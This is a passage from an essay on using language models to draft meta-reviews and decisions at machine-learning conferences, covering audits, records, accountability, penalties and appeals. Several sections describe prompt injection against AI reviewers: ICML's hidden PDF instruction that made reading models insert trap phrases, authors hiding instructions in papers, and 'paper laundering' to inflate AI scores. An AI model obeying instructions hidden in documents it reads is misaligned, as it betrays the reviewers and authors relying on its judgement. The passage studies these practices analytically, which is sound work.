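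For this comparison, the conference needs human decisions that the model hasn't influenced. It can draw papers at random, including ones the model rejected, and ask area chairs to decide them without seeing the model's text or verdict. Two area chairs should independently decide each paper using the same record, so that the conference can also measure how often they disagree.

If two area chairs disagree on 15% of papers, a sample of roughly 900 papers would give an 80% chance of detecting that the model disagrees with them on 20%. That requires 1,800 extra decisions, the normal load of 150 area chairs with 12 papers each, which is still far less work than having people decide every paper at a conference with 20,000 submissions.

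*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates human inconsistency by simulating new committees from a conference's ordinary scores instead of convening them. It checks this method against the 2014 NeurIPS experiment. But the method simulates a change of reviewers, so it can't show how often two area chairs would disagree about the same reviews.

Program chairs should also choose their tests before they see any results. Otherwise, they may report only the flattering ones. Guo recorded four plans for testing models against the ICLR 2027 decisions and had them publicly timestamped before the conference announced any decisions. The decisions are due on December 16, 2026.

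### Assigning the help at random

These checks examine the model, but area chairs may ignore its mistakes or make them worse. To measure how the tool affects their work, a conference has to choose at random which area chairs get it.

In 2026, NeurIPS ran an experiment on AI-assisted reviewing, led by Joydeep Biswas, who also worked on the AAAI pilot. Volunteers reviewed papers whose authors had agreed to take part. For each paper, the reviewer was randomly assigned to work without assistance, use a language model with minimal guidance, or use one with structured guidance. Area chairs then assessed the reviews without knowing which kind of help the reviewer had received. The system logged everything reviewers typed and all of the model's answers. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

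*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment that ICML ran that year. The conference randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a rule allowing limited help. Allowing help made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but had almost no effect on final decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help reported at least one forbidden use.

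Rule-breaking of this kind makes a tool look less influential than it is. If using it has the same average effect in both groups,

measured effect = true effect × (share who use it when offered − share who use it anyway)

If 90% of area chairs who are offered a summary read it, and 22.5% of those who aren't offered one make their own with a chatbot, the experiment will measure only about two thirds of the true effect. The organisers should therefore ask area chairs what they used and promise not to penalise them for honest answers.

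The NeurIPS design would transfer well to area chairs. An area chair with 12 papers could handle four without a summary, four with a summary available from the start, and four with a summary that appears only after she has recorded a provisional verdict and her main reason. Comparing her own decisions across the three conditions would control for differences in strictness between area chairs. However, she might carry habits from one paper to another, such as copying the summaries' structure.

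Senior area chairs could rate the resulting meta-reviews without knowing which condition each came from, and auditors could count unsupported claims and missed concerns. NeurIPS could also assign the conditions after area chairs write their initial meta-reviews, then measure how much each chair's list of concerns changes.

Detecting a three-percentage-point difference in acceptance rates would again take about 3,700 papers in each condition. If each area chair handled four papers per condition, more than 900 would have to volunteer, over half of the area chairs NeurIPS had in 2025. It might take far fewer papers to detect differences in unsupported claims.

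### Which records to keep

None of this works if the conference can't reconstruct what happened.

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Another version may give a different verdict |
| Full prompt, including any instructions that the software adds | To repeat the run and test other wordings |
| Paper, reviews, rebuttal and discussion as the model received them | To trace claims and vary the input |
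| Complete output, including discarded drafts | To see whether someone kept asking until the model gave the desired verdict |
| The area chair's edits, with times | To separate her judgement from the model's |

The software's own instructions can affect a model's ratings. In Guo's test, replacing the instructions in Anthropic's coding tool with a single line lowered Claude Opus 4.6's acceptance rate from 82% to 57%, but didn't change any of Opus 5.5's ratings.

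When the model runs, the conference has to save its own copy of the reviews and the paper, not just a link to the review page, because both can change later. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* notes that OpenReview, the platform many conferences use, overwrites reviewers' original ratings and makes them inaccessible after the rebuttal. Alharbi wanted the versions of accepted ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers had read, but could recover only 16 from the Internet Archive.

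Knowing what the area chair thought before she saw the model's output would also help auditors separate her opinion from the model's. ICLR already has a record of this because it requires area chairs to write a first assessment without AI.

These files would contain unpublished ideas, private comments about colleagues and the names of anonymous reviewers. The leak at ICLR 2026 showed how much harm exposing the names alone can do. An audit would also let more people read the files. The NeurIPS handbook forbids reviewers and area chairs from discussing a paper with colleagues who aren't assigned to it, or giving submitted code to unsanctioned language models. An auditor who pasted a thread into a public chatbot to trace its claims would expose confidential material in the way such rules are meant to prevent.

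The NeurIPS experiment replaces every identity in its logs with a random string. This makes a leak less harmful, but a reviewer who mentions "our 2023 paper" is still easy to identify. A conference should therefore limit the full records to a few auditors who have no conflict of interest with the paper, log each time they open a file, and set a date to delete the records after the appeals period. Deleting early protects reviewers, but makes it impossible to investigate a bias discovered two years later. Keeping the verdicts, model versions and broad research fields for longer would allow some later checks at much less risk.

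Authors can have more access to their own paper's trace, since they have already seen the reviews and written the rebuttal. Where a claim rests on the private discussion, the trace can record that without quoting the comment. The conference could also publish a digital fingerprint of each record on the day of the decision. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the reviews to outsiders, but an auditor could use it to confirm that nobody had rewritten the record after the authors complained.

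## Who is accountable when an automated meta-review is wrong?

If an audit finds a false claim in a meta-review, someone has to answer for it. Whoever is accountable for a decision must explain it, correct it if it is wrong, and bear the consequences. With an automated meta-review, these duties can fall to different people. A conference may punish the area chair who submitted the text, but only the program chairs can reverse the decision, and perhaps nobody can explain where the false claim came from.

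### One false sentence

Suppose the area chair had used the machine-written meta-review of the invented paper as her draft. It recommended rejection on the grounds that two reviewers doubted the method would work on larger collections of photographs. No reviewer had raised that doubt, and the model had probably misstated what Reviewer B wrote. The area chair submitted the draft on the evening of the deadline, and the program chairs followed her recommendation.

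| Party | What they knew | What they could have done | What they can correct now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chair | The reviews, if she still remembered them | Compare the draft with the reviews | Nothing by herself, once the decision is out |
| Program chairs | Her workload and deadline, and any test results for the tool | Test the tool, allow more time, demand a source for each claim | The decision |
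| Conference body | Complaints from earlier years | Require tests and set up an appeal procedure | Next year's rules |
| Model provider | How often the model misstates documents in general | Improve the model or publish its error rate | Later versions of the model |

The area chair had the best chance of catching the mistake, because she had both the draft and the reviews. Her senior area chair could have caught it too, but only by going back to the reviews. According to Kim and colleagues, who studied the use of language models at ICML 2026, the conference had 251 senior area chairs for 23,918 main-track papers, or about 95 papers each. They had five days to discuss the papers with their area chairs. Spending ten minutes on each paper would have taken about 16 hours.

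The provider couldn't have known that its model had misstated Reviewer B, and it may not have kept the exchange. The contracts described in AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* barred the provider from storing or logging submissions, or using them for anything except generating the AI reviews. This protects unpublished papers, but the conference therefore has to keep any record it would need to explain a mistake.

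Often the conference has no contract with the provider. Most of the area chairs who told Kim and colleagues which model they had used at ICML named ChatGPT. Of those who specified their type of access, nearly half had a free or standard version. If such a tool misstates a reviewer's view, the program chairs may never learn that an area chair used it, and they can't ask the provider for the conversation.

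### What the conferences require

Conferences disagree about whether area chairs may use language models, and some have relaxed their rules. In 2025, NeurIPS told area chairs not to share submissions with any language model. Its *Main Track Handbook 2026* (2026) narrowed this ban to "unsanctioned" models. The conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT) has also relaxed its rules for authors. *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, by Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), now allows them to use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility. AISTATS's *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025) for the 2026 conference still prohibit using language models to write meta-reviews.

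| Conference | May an area chair use a model for the meta-review? | Penalties named for area chairs |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2026 | The conference planned to supply a summary of the reviews and discussion | None in the overview |
| AISTATS 2026 | Not to write it | None in the area chair guidelines |
| ICLR 2027 | Yes, to a limited extent and with disclosure | Rejection of all her own papers, limits on future submissions |
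| ICML 2026 | No | Sanctions, including rejection of her own papers |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Not if it means sharing submissions with an unsanctioned model | Rejection of her own papers or a ban, for very poor meta-reviews |

ICLR's rules do the most to make a mistake explainable. An area chair who uses a model must submit her own original assessment and her exchanges with the model, including every prompt. In the invented case, a senior area chair could read these files and see that the doubt about larger collections first appeared in the model's draft. But ICLR doesn't show authors the original assessment, so they depend on someone else to check it. Under the conference's 2026 rules, anyone who submitted a model's falsehoods already bore the consequences, whether in a review or a meta-review.

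In an FAQ about its 2026 pilot, AAAI addressed who is responsible when an AI-assisted review is wrong or harmful. It said that people make all the decisions and that senior program committee members must exclude harmful content. But most people would not call a false statement about a paper's experiments harmful content, and AAAI's answer does not make anyone responsible for finding such errors.

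Everyone received the AI review, and AAAI let authors rebut it as they would a human one. The system would not revise its review, but the human reviewers could consider the reply. Authors could also flag serious problems in a comment visible only to senior committee members and those above them. They could not challenge the planned AI summary of the discussion, which was intended for the people recommending decisions, because it was to appear after the rebuttal and authors would never see it.

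CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, has gone further in explaining what human responsibility involves. Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, state that no AI system decides whether a paper is accepted or rejected. They add that saying "human in the loop" is not sufficient. People also need to know what the system produces, who sees it, what they should do with it, and what happens if they disagree with it. The organisers therefore answer six questions about each tool:

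- What problem should it solve?
- What does it do?
- What does it not do?
- Where does human judgement come in?
- How have the organisers tested it?
- What are its known limitations and safeguards?

The tools handle other tasks, such as checking whether submissions are complete and matching papers with reviewers, but the same questions would suit a tool that drafts meta-reviews. An organiser who had to explain how the tool was tested would need to know how often it misstates what reviewers wrote. A seventh question about how an author can get a mistake corrected would be useful, because none of the six covers this.

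Publishing the answers early also gives people time to object. On August 27, 2026, Crichton (2026) drew attention to a plan for CHI's area chairs to read AI-generated summaries of papers and reject 40% to 50% of submissions at that stage. The same day, Echtler (2026) asked the organisers to publish the prompt or rubric and name the model. Two days later, Cox and colleagues listed an AI-assisted report for this stage as "not used in CHI 2027 peer review". It is unclear whether the objections influenced this.

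### Rules that people break

ICML 2026 had two policies for reviewers. The conservative one banned language models. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their text, but not to summarise the paper, identify its weaknesses or outline the review. The conference's instructions barred area chairs from using generative AI at all. ICML also didn't tell area chairs which policy a reviewer was following, and asked them to take reviews at face value. An area chair who wrote her whole meta-review herself could therefore still repeat a false claim made by a reviewer's chatbot.

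Many area chairs ignored the ban or didn't know about it. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 75 of 160 said they had used a model for their duties. Of the 72 who described how, 46% had used it to combine the reviewers' views, and 6% to draft part of a meta-review. Others avoided models because they weren't sure whether the rules allowed them.

Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance on language models. This contradicts the instructions, even though all four of ICML's program chairs co-wrote the paper. ICML may have added the ban late, or the program chairs may have forgotten two sentences on a long page. Either way, it would be hard to justify punishing an area chair for breaking a rule that the program chairs had apparently overlooked.

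The reviewers had clear rules, but 22.5% of those surveyed under the ban and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy broke those too. People who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what the rules allowed.

In its experiment on the two policies, ICML accepted 27.0% of the 1,686 papers it had randomly switched to the ban and 26.5% of the 15,191 that stayed under the permissive policy. The difference is within the margin of error of about two percentage points. This doesn't show that automated meta-reviews would be harmless, because the experiment changed the rules only for reviewers. The acceptance rate would also have stayed the same if wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections were equal in number, even though some authors would have had good papers rejected.

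ICML also tried to catch reviewers who broke the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid an instruction in each submitted PDF. The instruction was for any language model reading the file to include in its review two phrases that the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They put the probability of falsely flagging even one review covered by the ban at 1 in 10,000.

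The trap caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 of the reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. If the survey is representative, nearly 3,000 reviewers under the ban used a model, so the trap caught fewer than one in five. It worked only on people who gave a model the PDF and copied its output with the phrases intact. It would be even less useful against automated meta-reviews, because an area chair can paste the reviews into a chatbot without uploading the paper.

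### Blame without control

Organisers can reply that a person submits every meta-review and is responsible for it. Authors then know whom to hold responsible, but that person may have had little chance to prevent the mistake.

An area chair with 15 papers has about 60 reviews to consider, plus the rebuttals and discussions. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, Mao (2026) describes having to find time on weekends for 16 assigned papers and finding it hard. If comparing a draft meta-review with all of this material takes 45 minutes, 15 drafts take more than 11 hours. ICML's area chairs had one day for this after the discussion closed, and starting earlier meant missing the last comments.

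Checking also becomes less rewarding as the tool improves. If 2% of drafts contained a false claim serious enough to change the decision, an area chair with 15 papers a year would get one about every three years. She could check carefully at two conferences in a row, find nothing, and reasonably conclude that the drafts are reliable. At a conference the size of ICML 2026, the same error rate would affect around 480 papers. Only the program chairs could notice this, by checking a random sample, and individual area chairs could not replace that check however careful they were.

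An area chair may also accept the automated draft because disagreeing with it takes more work. AISTATS expects area chairs to justify in detail any decision to overrule unanimous reviewers, which makes sense because several people have read the paper. If a conference required the same of area chairs who depart from a model's recommendation, accepting the recommendation would be the easiest option. It would be fairer to require the same explanation whether she follows the model or not.

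Most area chairs who used models at ICML didn't feel that they had lost control. Of the 73 who answered, 66% reported no change in their sense of ownership of the meta-review, 21% an increase and 14% a decrease. But they had chosen the tools themselves, and few had used them for drafting. Area chairs who received a finished draft from the conference might feel differently. Area chairs can also feel ownership of a meta-review and still miss an error in it.

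Her share of the blame therefore depends on who introduced the tool. If she used a chatbot that the conference had clearly banned, the false sentence is mainly her fault, although the program chairs still have to correct the decision. If the conference gave her the draft, the program chairs should answer for the tool's error rate and for whether she had time to check its work. She should answer for what she could realistically judge, such as whether the authors had addressed the concerns she had listed herself. If the system decides without an area chair, the program chairs and the conference body bear all of the responsibility.

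### Does a signature change behaviour?

Defenders of naming a human can reply that the threat of a penalty makes people more careful. An area chair who could lose her own papers over a false sentence has good reason to reread the reviews, even if she is busy. She might also decide not to use a draft she has no time to check. On this view, naming her is useful because it changes how she acts before the decision, whether or not she deserves all the blame afterwards.

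ICML's results support part of this argument, since they indicate that people respond to a rule they have agreed to follow. Only 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban reported using a model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. Among reviewers assigned to a policy at random, a detector classified 48% of the reviews under the ban as written by humans and 35% of those under the permissive policy. The detector is imperfect, but its results are consistent with the survey.

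The experiment doesn't show how much the penalties contributed, because reviewers under both policies faced them. The trap was publicly known for almost the whole reviewing period, and 506 people still fell into it. ICML announced the 497 rejections on March 18, after the main deadline for reviews, so the announcement could have influenced only late reviews and later conferences.

Some evidence also suggests that making reviewers formally responsible for their reviews doesn't guarantee that they are confident in them. ICML made reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used. Yet 17% of the surveyed reviewers who had used a model would not stand behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. Kim and colleagues didn't ask this of reviewers who had worked without a model, so the figure could be just as high among them. Most users said they had checked the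 model's output very or extremely carefully, but nobody verified this.

All of this evidence concerns reviewers. No conference has tested whether the threat of penalties makes area chairs better at catching mistakes in a machine-written draft. A conference could test this safely with papers from earlier years. The organisers would plant false claims in some of the drafts, warn half of the area chairs about penalties for missed errors, and compare how many errors each half found.

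A penalty also needs to suit the kind of error it is meant to prevent. At NeurIPS, the program chairs may sanction an area chair who submits meta-reviews of "demonstrably poor quality" despite support and guidance. The Scientific Integrity Chair and the Ethics Board review such cases. This process would suit an area chair who writes two careless lines per paper, but a fluent page with one false sentence doesn't look poor, so the organisers would probably never examine it unless the paper's authors complained.

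A second measure in the same pilot could even encourage area chairs to accept drafts unread. NeurIPS withholds the reviews of area chairs' own submissions until they finish their meta-reviews, up to a maximum delay. This gives them a strong incentive to finish on time, and accepting a ready-made draft is the quickest way to do so.

Penalties can also discourage honesty. An area chair who tells ICLR that she used a model has to submit extra documents, which the conference could later use against her. If she doesn't tell, she avoids the work and most of the risk. Some ICML survey respondents concluded that conferences should stop policing the use of models and judge reviewers by the quality of the reviews they sign. Several also wanted the conference to provide an approved model and log its use. NeurIPS built such an interface into its reviewing platform for the 2026 experiment with reviewers.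 If area chairs had one too, the conference would have a record of what the model wrote without relying on them to disclose it.

Finally, punishing someone doesn't repair the decision. ICML's penalties also hit the offending reviewers' co-authors, who lost their papers because of reviews they hadn't written. The organisers did more for the papers under review by deleting the offending reviews and leaving area chairs time to find replacements. The NeurIPS pilot sets out penalties for poor meta-reviews but no procedure for reconsidering the affected papers.

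### What authors would need to contest a decision

Most existing remedies are available only before the decision. When asked how authors could appeal AI-generated evaluations, AAAI pointed to the rebuttal and the confidential comment, and mentioned no appeal after the decision. During the 2026 discussion period, ICLR invited authors to send area chairs and senior area chairs a confidential message if a review contained many false claims or invented references. Authors had to supply the evidence. Neither remedy would help with a false sentence that first appears in the final meta-review.

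NeurIPS's initial meta-review offers better protection because authors and reviewers can read it before the rebuttal, although the organisers introduced it for another purpose. If the doubt about larger collections had appeared there, the authors could have replied that no reviewer had raised it, and Reviewer B could have confirmed this. The area chair may still add a false claim when she revises the text after the discussion.

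ICML's instructions to area chairs, ICLR's policy on AI in meta-reviews and NeurIPS's announcement of its pilot don't mention an appeal against a final decision either. Authors can always write to the program chairs, but an email doesn't oblige anyone to reopen the case. To contest the decision on the invented paper effectively, its authors would need several things:

- **Disclosure.** They need to know that a model took part, and whether it summarised the reviews, drafted the text or recommended the verdict.
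- **Sources.** They need to see which passage each claim is based on, and someone with access has to check any passage from the private discussion for them.
- **A different judge.** The area chair who submitted the text may be reluctant to admit a mistake that could cost her own papers.
- **A remedy.** Whoever hears the complaint must be able to change the decision, or at least have someone with that power reconsider it before the programme is final.

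Disclosing that a model was used is less important than it seems, because authors have a valid complaint whenever a meta-review misstates what a reviewer said, whether a model or an area chair wrote it. A conference that allowed appeals only against automated text would have to determine who wrote each sentence, which is often impossible. But knowing that a model was involved helps the program chairs look for the same mistake in other papers' meta-reviews.

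A misstatement shouldn't automatically lead to acceptance. The person hearing the complaint could delete the false claim and ask whether the remaining reasons justify rejection. In the invented case, none remain, so another area chair should decide on the paper from the original record without seeing the draft. If the meta-review had also identified a serious gap in the proof, the conference could correct the text and let the rejection stand.

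The timetable leaves room for a short correction period. ICML's meta-reviews were due on April 13, and authors received the decisions on April 30. At AISTATS 2026, the gap ran from December 15 to January 22. In that gap, a conference could give authors three days to check what the meta-review claims about the reviews and the rebuttal. It could withhold the verdict so authors would be less tempted to argue about the decision.

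The extra work depends mostly on how many authors complain. About 18,100 submissions to ICML 2026 ended in rejection or withdrawal. If 5% of these had led to a complaint about a factual claim, each senior area chair would have had fewer than four cases, and if half had, about 36. Since a chatbot can write a plausible complaint in seconds, the conference should accept only complaints that quote the false claim and, where authors can see it, the passage that contradicts it.

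Even a good appeal procedure would find only some of the mistakes. Authors have no reason to report a meta-review that credits them with an experiment they never ran, and reviewers who would notice the error may have stopped following the paper. The program chairs would still need to check a random sample of acceptances themselves.

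## If a model judged better than area chairs, should it decide?

Many arguments against letting a model decide are based on the mistakes it makes, and newer models may make fewer. If a model judged papers better than area chairs do, those arguments would no longer hold, but three other objections would remain.

### Claude against well-paid experts

The strongest evidence for machine judgement so far comes from Harvard. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares a language model's reviews with those from rapidPeer, a service that comments on researchers' drafts before they go to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are paid well to read the whole manuscript and write at least a page and a half. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high. The sample contains every eligible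 submission from 2019 to 2026, with 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews.

In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In one, it had only the manuscript and rapidPeer's instructions to reviewers. In the other, it had a purpose-written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews in pairs. It first picked which of seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, applied to the manuscript. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each applicable area, and scored both from 0 to 10. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

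King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that AI reviews written with web search won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons. In the other two, GPT-5.5's choice changed when the order of the reviews changed. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. A separate audit checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. It judged a claim wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) for the AI reviews written without web search, and in 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews.

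A model may rate reviews higher just because they are in an AI's style, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in that style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their lead, both in this test and when the comparison covered only reviews of similar length.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several objections to the study. Nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, a model had defined the areas for comparison, and the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' fields. The editors also hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a criticism of a manuscript sounded useful but not whether it was right.

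The 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did have the right expertise, and their ratings also favored AI. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of correctness, significance and evidence, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Journals' own comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite two. In the first, which covered 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the second, which covered 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. On balance, the best models probably write better reviews than most experts, at least for authors who want to improve a draft.

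King and Worthington don't propose letting a model decide. In one arrangement they sketch, which Turner summarises, a journal publishes an official review prompt. Authors run it on their own draft, revise, and submit the final AI review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. The editor reads these alongside a second AI review, generated from a prompt the journal keeps private. The editor then calls in human reviewers for hard cases and makes the decision.

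### From better reviews to better decisions

rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a specific standard. The experiment therefore left out the judgement that an area chair has to make. It also didn't measure whether authors produced better papers after reading the AI reviews.

A model that writes good review comments can still make bad acceptance decisions. Verma led a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, following the field's reviewer guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter. Newer models can instead accept too few papers. The latest Claude Opus accepted only 12% of Guo's sample from ICLR 2027.

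Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI scores on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI scores. The comparison is biased towards the human scores, because there were usually more of them to average and area chairs may have discounted reviews that looked machine-written. But it provides no evidence that models already judge better.

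Getting from King and Worthington's result to a case for machine decisions would take several more steps.

| What the model would have to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Find real faults and make few false claims | Good, for reviews meant to help authors revise |
| Tell decisive faults from minor ones | Weak. AAAI's survey respondents thought its AI reviews more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues |
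| Weigh the faults against the importance of the result | Weak. ICLR's program chairs find that AI systems have poor taste in research questions |
| Beat area chairs who have the same reviews, rebuttal and discussion, on a measure other than past decisions | None |

Suppose researchers fill these gaps and find that a model is wrong about 15% of papers, while area chairs are wrong about 20%. At a conference with 20,000 submissions, letting the model decide would result in 1,000 fewer wrong decisions a year. That is a strong argument, and anyone who wants area chairs to keep deciding has to explain what would justify the extra mistakes.

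### One judge for a whole field

One possible reason to leave the decision to area chairs is that resubmitting a paper would correct fewer of the model's mistakes. Suppose area chairs wrongly reject 20% of good papers and the model only 15%, and that authors submit each paper to up to three conferences. If area chairs' mistakes are independent, all three conferences will reject 0.2³ of the good papers, or 8 in 1,000. If all three use the same model and it repeats its mistakes on the same paper, they will reject 150 in 1,000, even though the model is more accurate on any single decision.

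Area chairs' mistakes aren't fully independent, because an unfashionable topic can put off three committees in a row. The human figure is therefore higher than 8, but even ten times that would be well below 150.

The 150 papers probably wouldn't be a random selection either. In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, an editor recalls choosing a reviewer for their expertise in a manuscript's theory and receiving comments almost entirely about its methods. The second report also concentrated on the statistics and had a very similar structure. If a model with the same focus on methods made the decisions, papers whose main value was theoretical might do badly everywhere.

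Models also repeat phrases from one review to the next. When Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers, those using Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The most common phrases in ICLR's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

#### Reviews that repeat each other

The reviews that an automated meta-reviewer would read are becoming more alike too. *Twice-Told Critiques* measures how many problems two reviews of the same paper share:

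overlap = problems that both reviews raise / problems in the shorter list

If Reviewer C lists six problems with the invented paper on shrinking networks, Reviewer D lists eight, and one problem is on both lists, the overlap is 1/6, or 17%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviewers raised slightly more problems each (7.3, up from 7.2), but a third review added only 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12.

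In 2026 and 2027, two reviews flagged by a detector as model-written overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Shared style explains little of this, because having a model rewrite older human reviews from an outline of their points raised the overlap by only 0.9 points. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If overlap had risen by only that much for all pairs, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. This doesn't prove that language models caused the rest. A model also did the matching, but three other models that repeated the procedure on a smaller sample found a rise too.

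Reviewers already submit a lot of text that they didn't write. Baumann and colleagues used labels from a commercial detector, which classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. The true share is uncertain, since another detector's estimate was only 5% in a smaller sample. But if 21% is right and these reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews had at least one written by a model, and about 20% had two or more. For those papers, an automated meta-reviewer would partly be summarising text written by other models.

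The effect could build up if developers train new systems on such reviews. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), models trained on machine-written reviews gave a narrower range of ratings and wrote more similar texts. The experiments covered two rounds of training with one family of models, so they can't show how strong the effect would become in practice.

#### Can conferences keep the variety?

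A defender of machine decisions can answer that variety isn't valuable in itself. Four reviewers who all find the same gap in a proof are more useful than four who each find something trivial, and *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* acknowledges that more diverse reviews aren't necessarily better. Human reviewers also share prejudices, including the resistance to unorthodox findings that King and Worthington list among peer review's known faults.

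Designers can also make automated reviews more varied. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system of cooperating components whose literature searches and questions about the paper vary slightly from run to run. It scored 0.31 on a measure of how much its reviews differ, compared with 0.43 for human committees and at most 0.25 for the other automated systems. Conferences could also use different models from one another, although models from different companies still share many errors.

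These remedies would reduce the problem but not remove it. The objection to machine decisions remains serious even if the model is more accurate than any area chair, because authors could no longer count on a different judge next time. The objection is weaker against summaries and drafts. Summaries from the same model may pull all area chairs in one direction, but each chair can still read the reviews and disagree. One AI reviewer among several people also does less harm than a panel of AI reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as another human did (25.8%). But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans.

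### Authors who write for the judge

A test of a model's accuracy uses papers whose authors weren't writing for that model. Once a conference announces that a model will decide, authors have a reason to find out what it rates highly and write accordingly, so the measured accuracy may no longer hold.

Much of this adaptation would be honest. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that even a tool meant only to tell human reviewers which checks a paper passed will encourage more work that passes those checks. Authors may then neglect things the checks don't reward, such as better theory or exploratory research. The researchers behind the invented method might drop their theorem and add a fourth collection of photographs, because a model could count the experiments more easily than it could assess the theorem.

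Authors could also adapt in ways that leave the science unchanged. Baumann and colleagues use the term "paper laundering" for having a language model rewrite papers to appeal to AI reviewers without improving their content. When they tried it, the AI reviewers' scores, which had averaged 6.1 with Claude and 7.3 with GPT, rose by 0.45 points. The rewritten papers also became more similar to one another. If everyone did this at a conference that accepted a fixed share of papers, nobody would gain much, but an author who refused would fall behind. ThePrint quotes the researchers' warning that scientific writing would converge on "whatever style the AI reviewer rewards".

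Some authors cheat by hiding instructions in a paper for any model that reads it. ICML's trap for reviewers also relied on models following hidden instructions. Skill at reviewing doesn't protect a system from manipulation. *Beyond Imitation* reports that its own review system detects errors at a high rate, but also finds that automated review systems remain vulnerable to manipulation.

Most conferences forbid hidden instructions and reject papers found to contain them. They can't treat laundering the same way, because ICML and others allow authors to use language models for writing. No rule could easily separate a rewrite that makes an argument clearer from one that only makes it more appealing to a model.

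Authors have always written for their judges, and area chairs can be swayed by fashionable topics and confident prose. A public model would make this easier to exploit, because an author could test twenty versions of an abstract on it in an evening. Authors don't know who their area chair will be and can't test drafts on her.

Authors can also benefit from testing their papers on the judging model before they submit. Turner recounts how Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, gave Claude a paper he had already submitted elsewhere. Claude recommended rejecting it and running two more studies, and Bloom wished he had run the check earlier. King and Worthington's proposal would encourage authors to run such checks, while the private second prompt would make it harder to tailor a paper to the model. But authors can't object to instructions they have never seen, so a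 conference could release the private prompt after the decisions and write a new one each year.

Authors gain most from manipulating a model when its verdict is final, so this objection is strongest against machine decisions and nearly as strong against recommendations that area chairs usually follow. Authors have less to gain from manipulating a summary. If the model summarises only the reviews and the discussion, they control only their own replies, and an area chair who wonders whether a rebuttal filled the gap in a proof can read it herself. A draft meta-review is riskier, because a persuasive rebuttal could shape the wording of the argument she submits.

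### What researchers owe each other

The remaining objection, about who has the right to judge, would apply even to a model that nobody could fool and whose mistakes were rare and scattered. When the ecologist Timothée Poisot received a review that ChatGPT had evidently written, he objected that he had submitted his manuscript to get comments from his peers. Without such comments, he wrote, "the entire social contract of peer review is gone", as DailyAI's *AI stirs up trouble in the science peer review process* (2025) reports. Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* (2026) makes the same argument in its title.

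*Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) states that PREreview, an online community that publishes reviews of research, expects people to author all reviews. The community doesn't forbid help from AI, but wants readers to know about it. Erz considers language models excellent at reviewing and runs his own papers through one before showing them to colleagues, but he still agrees with those who want peer review to stay human.

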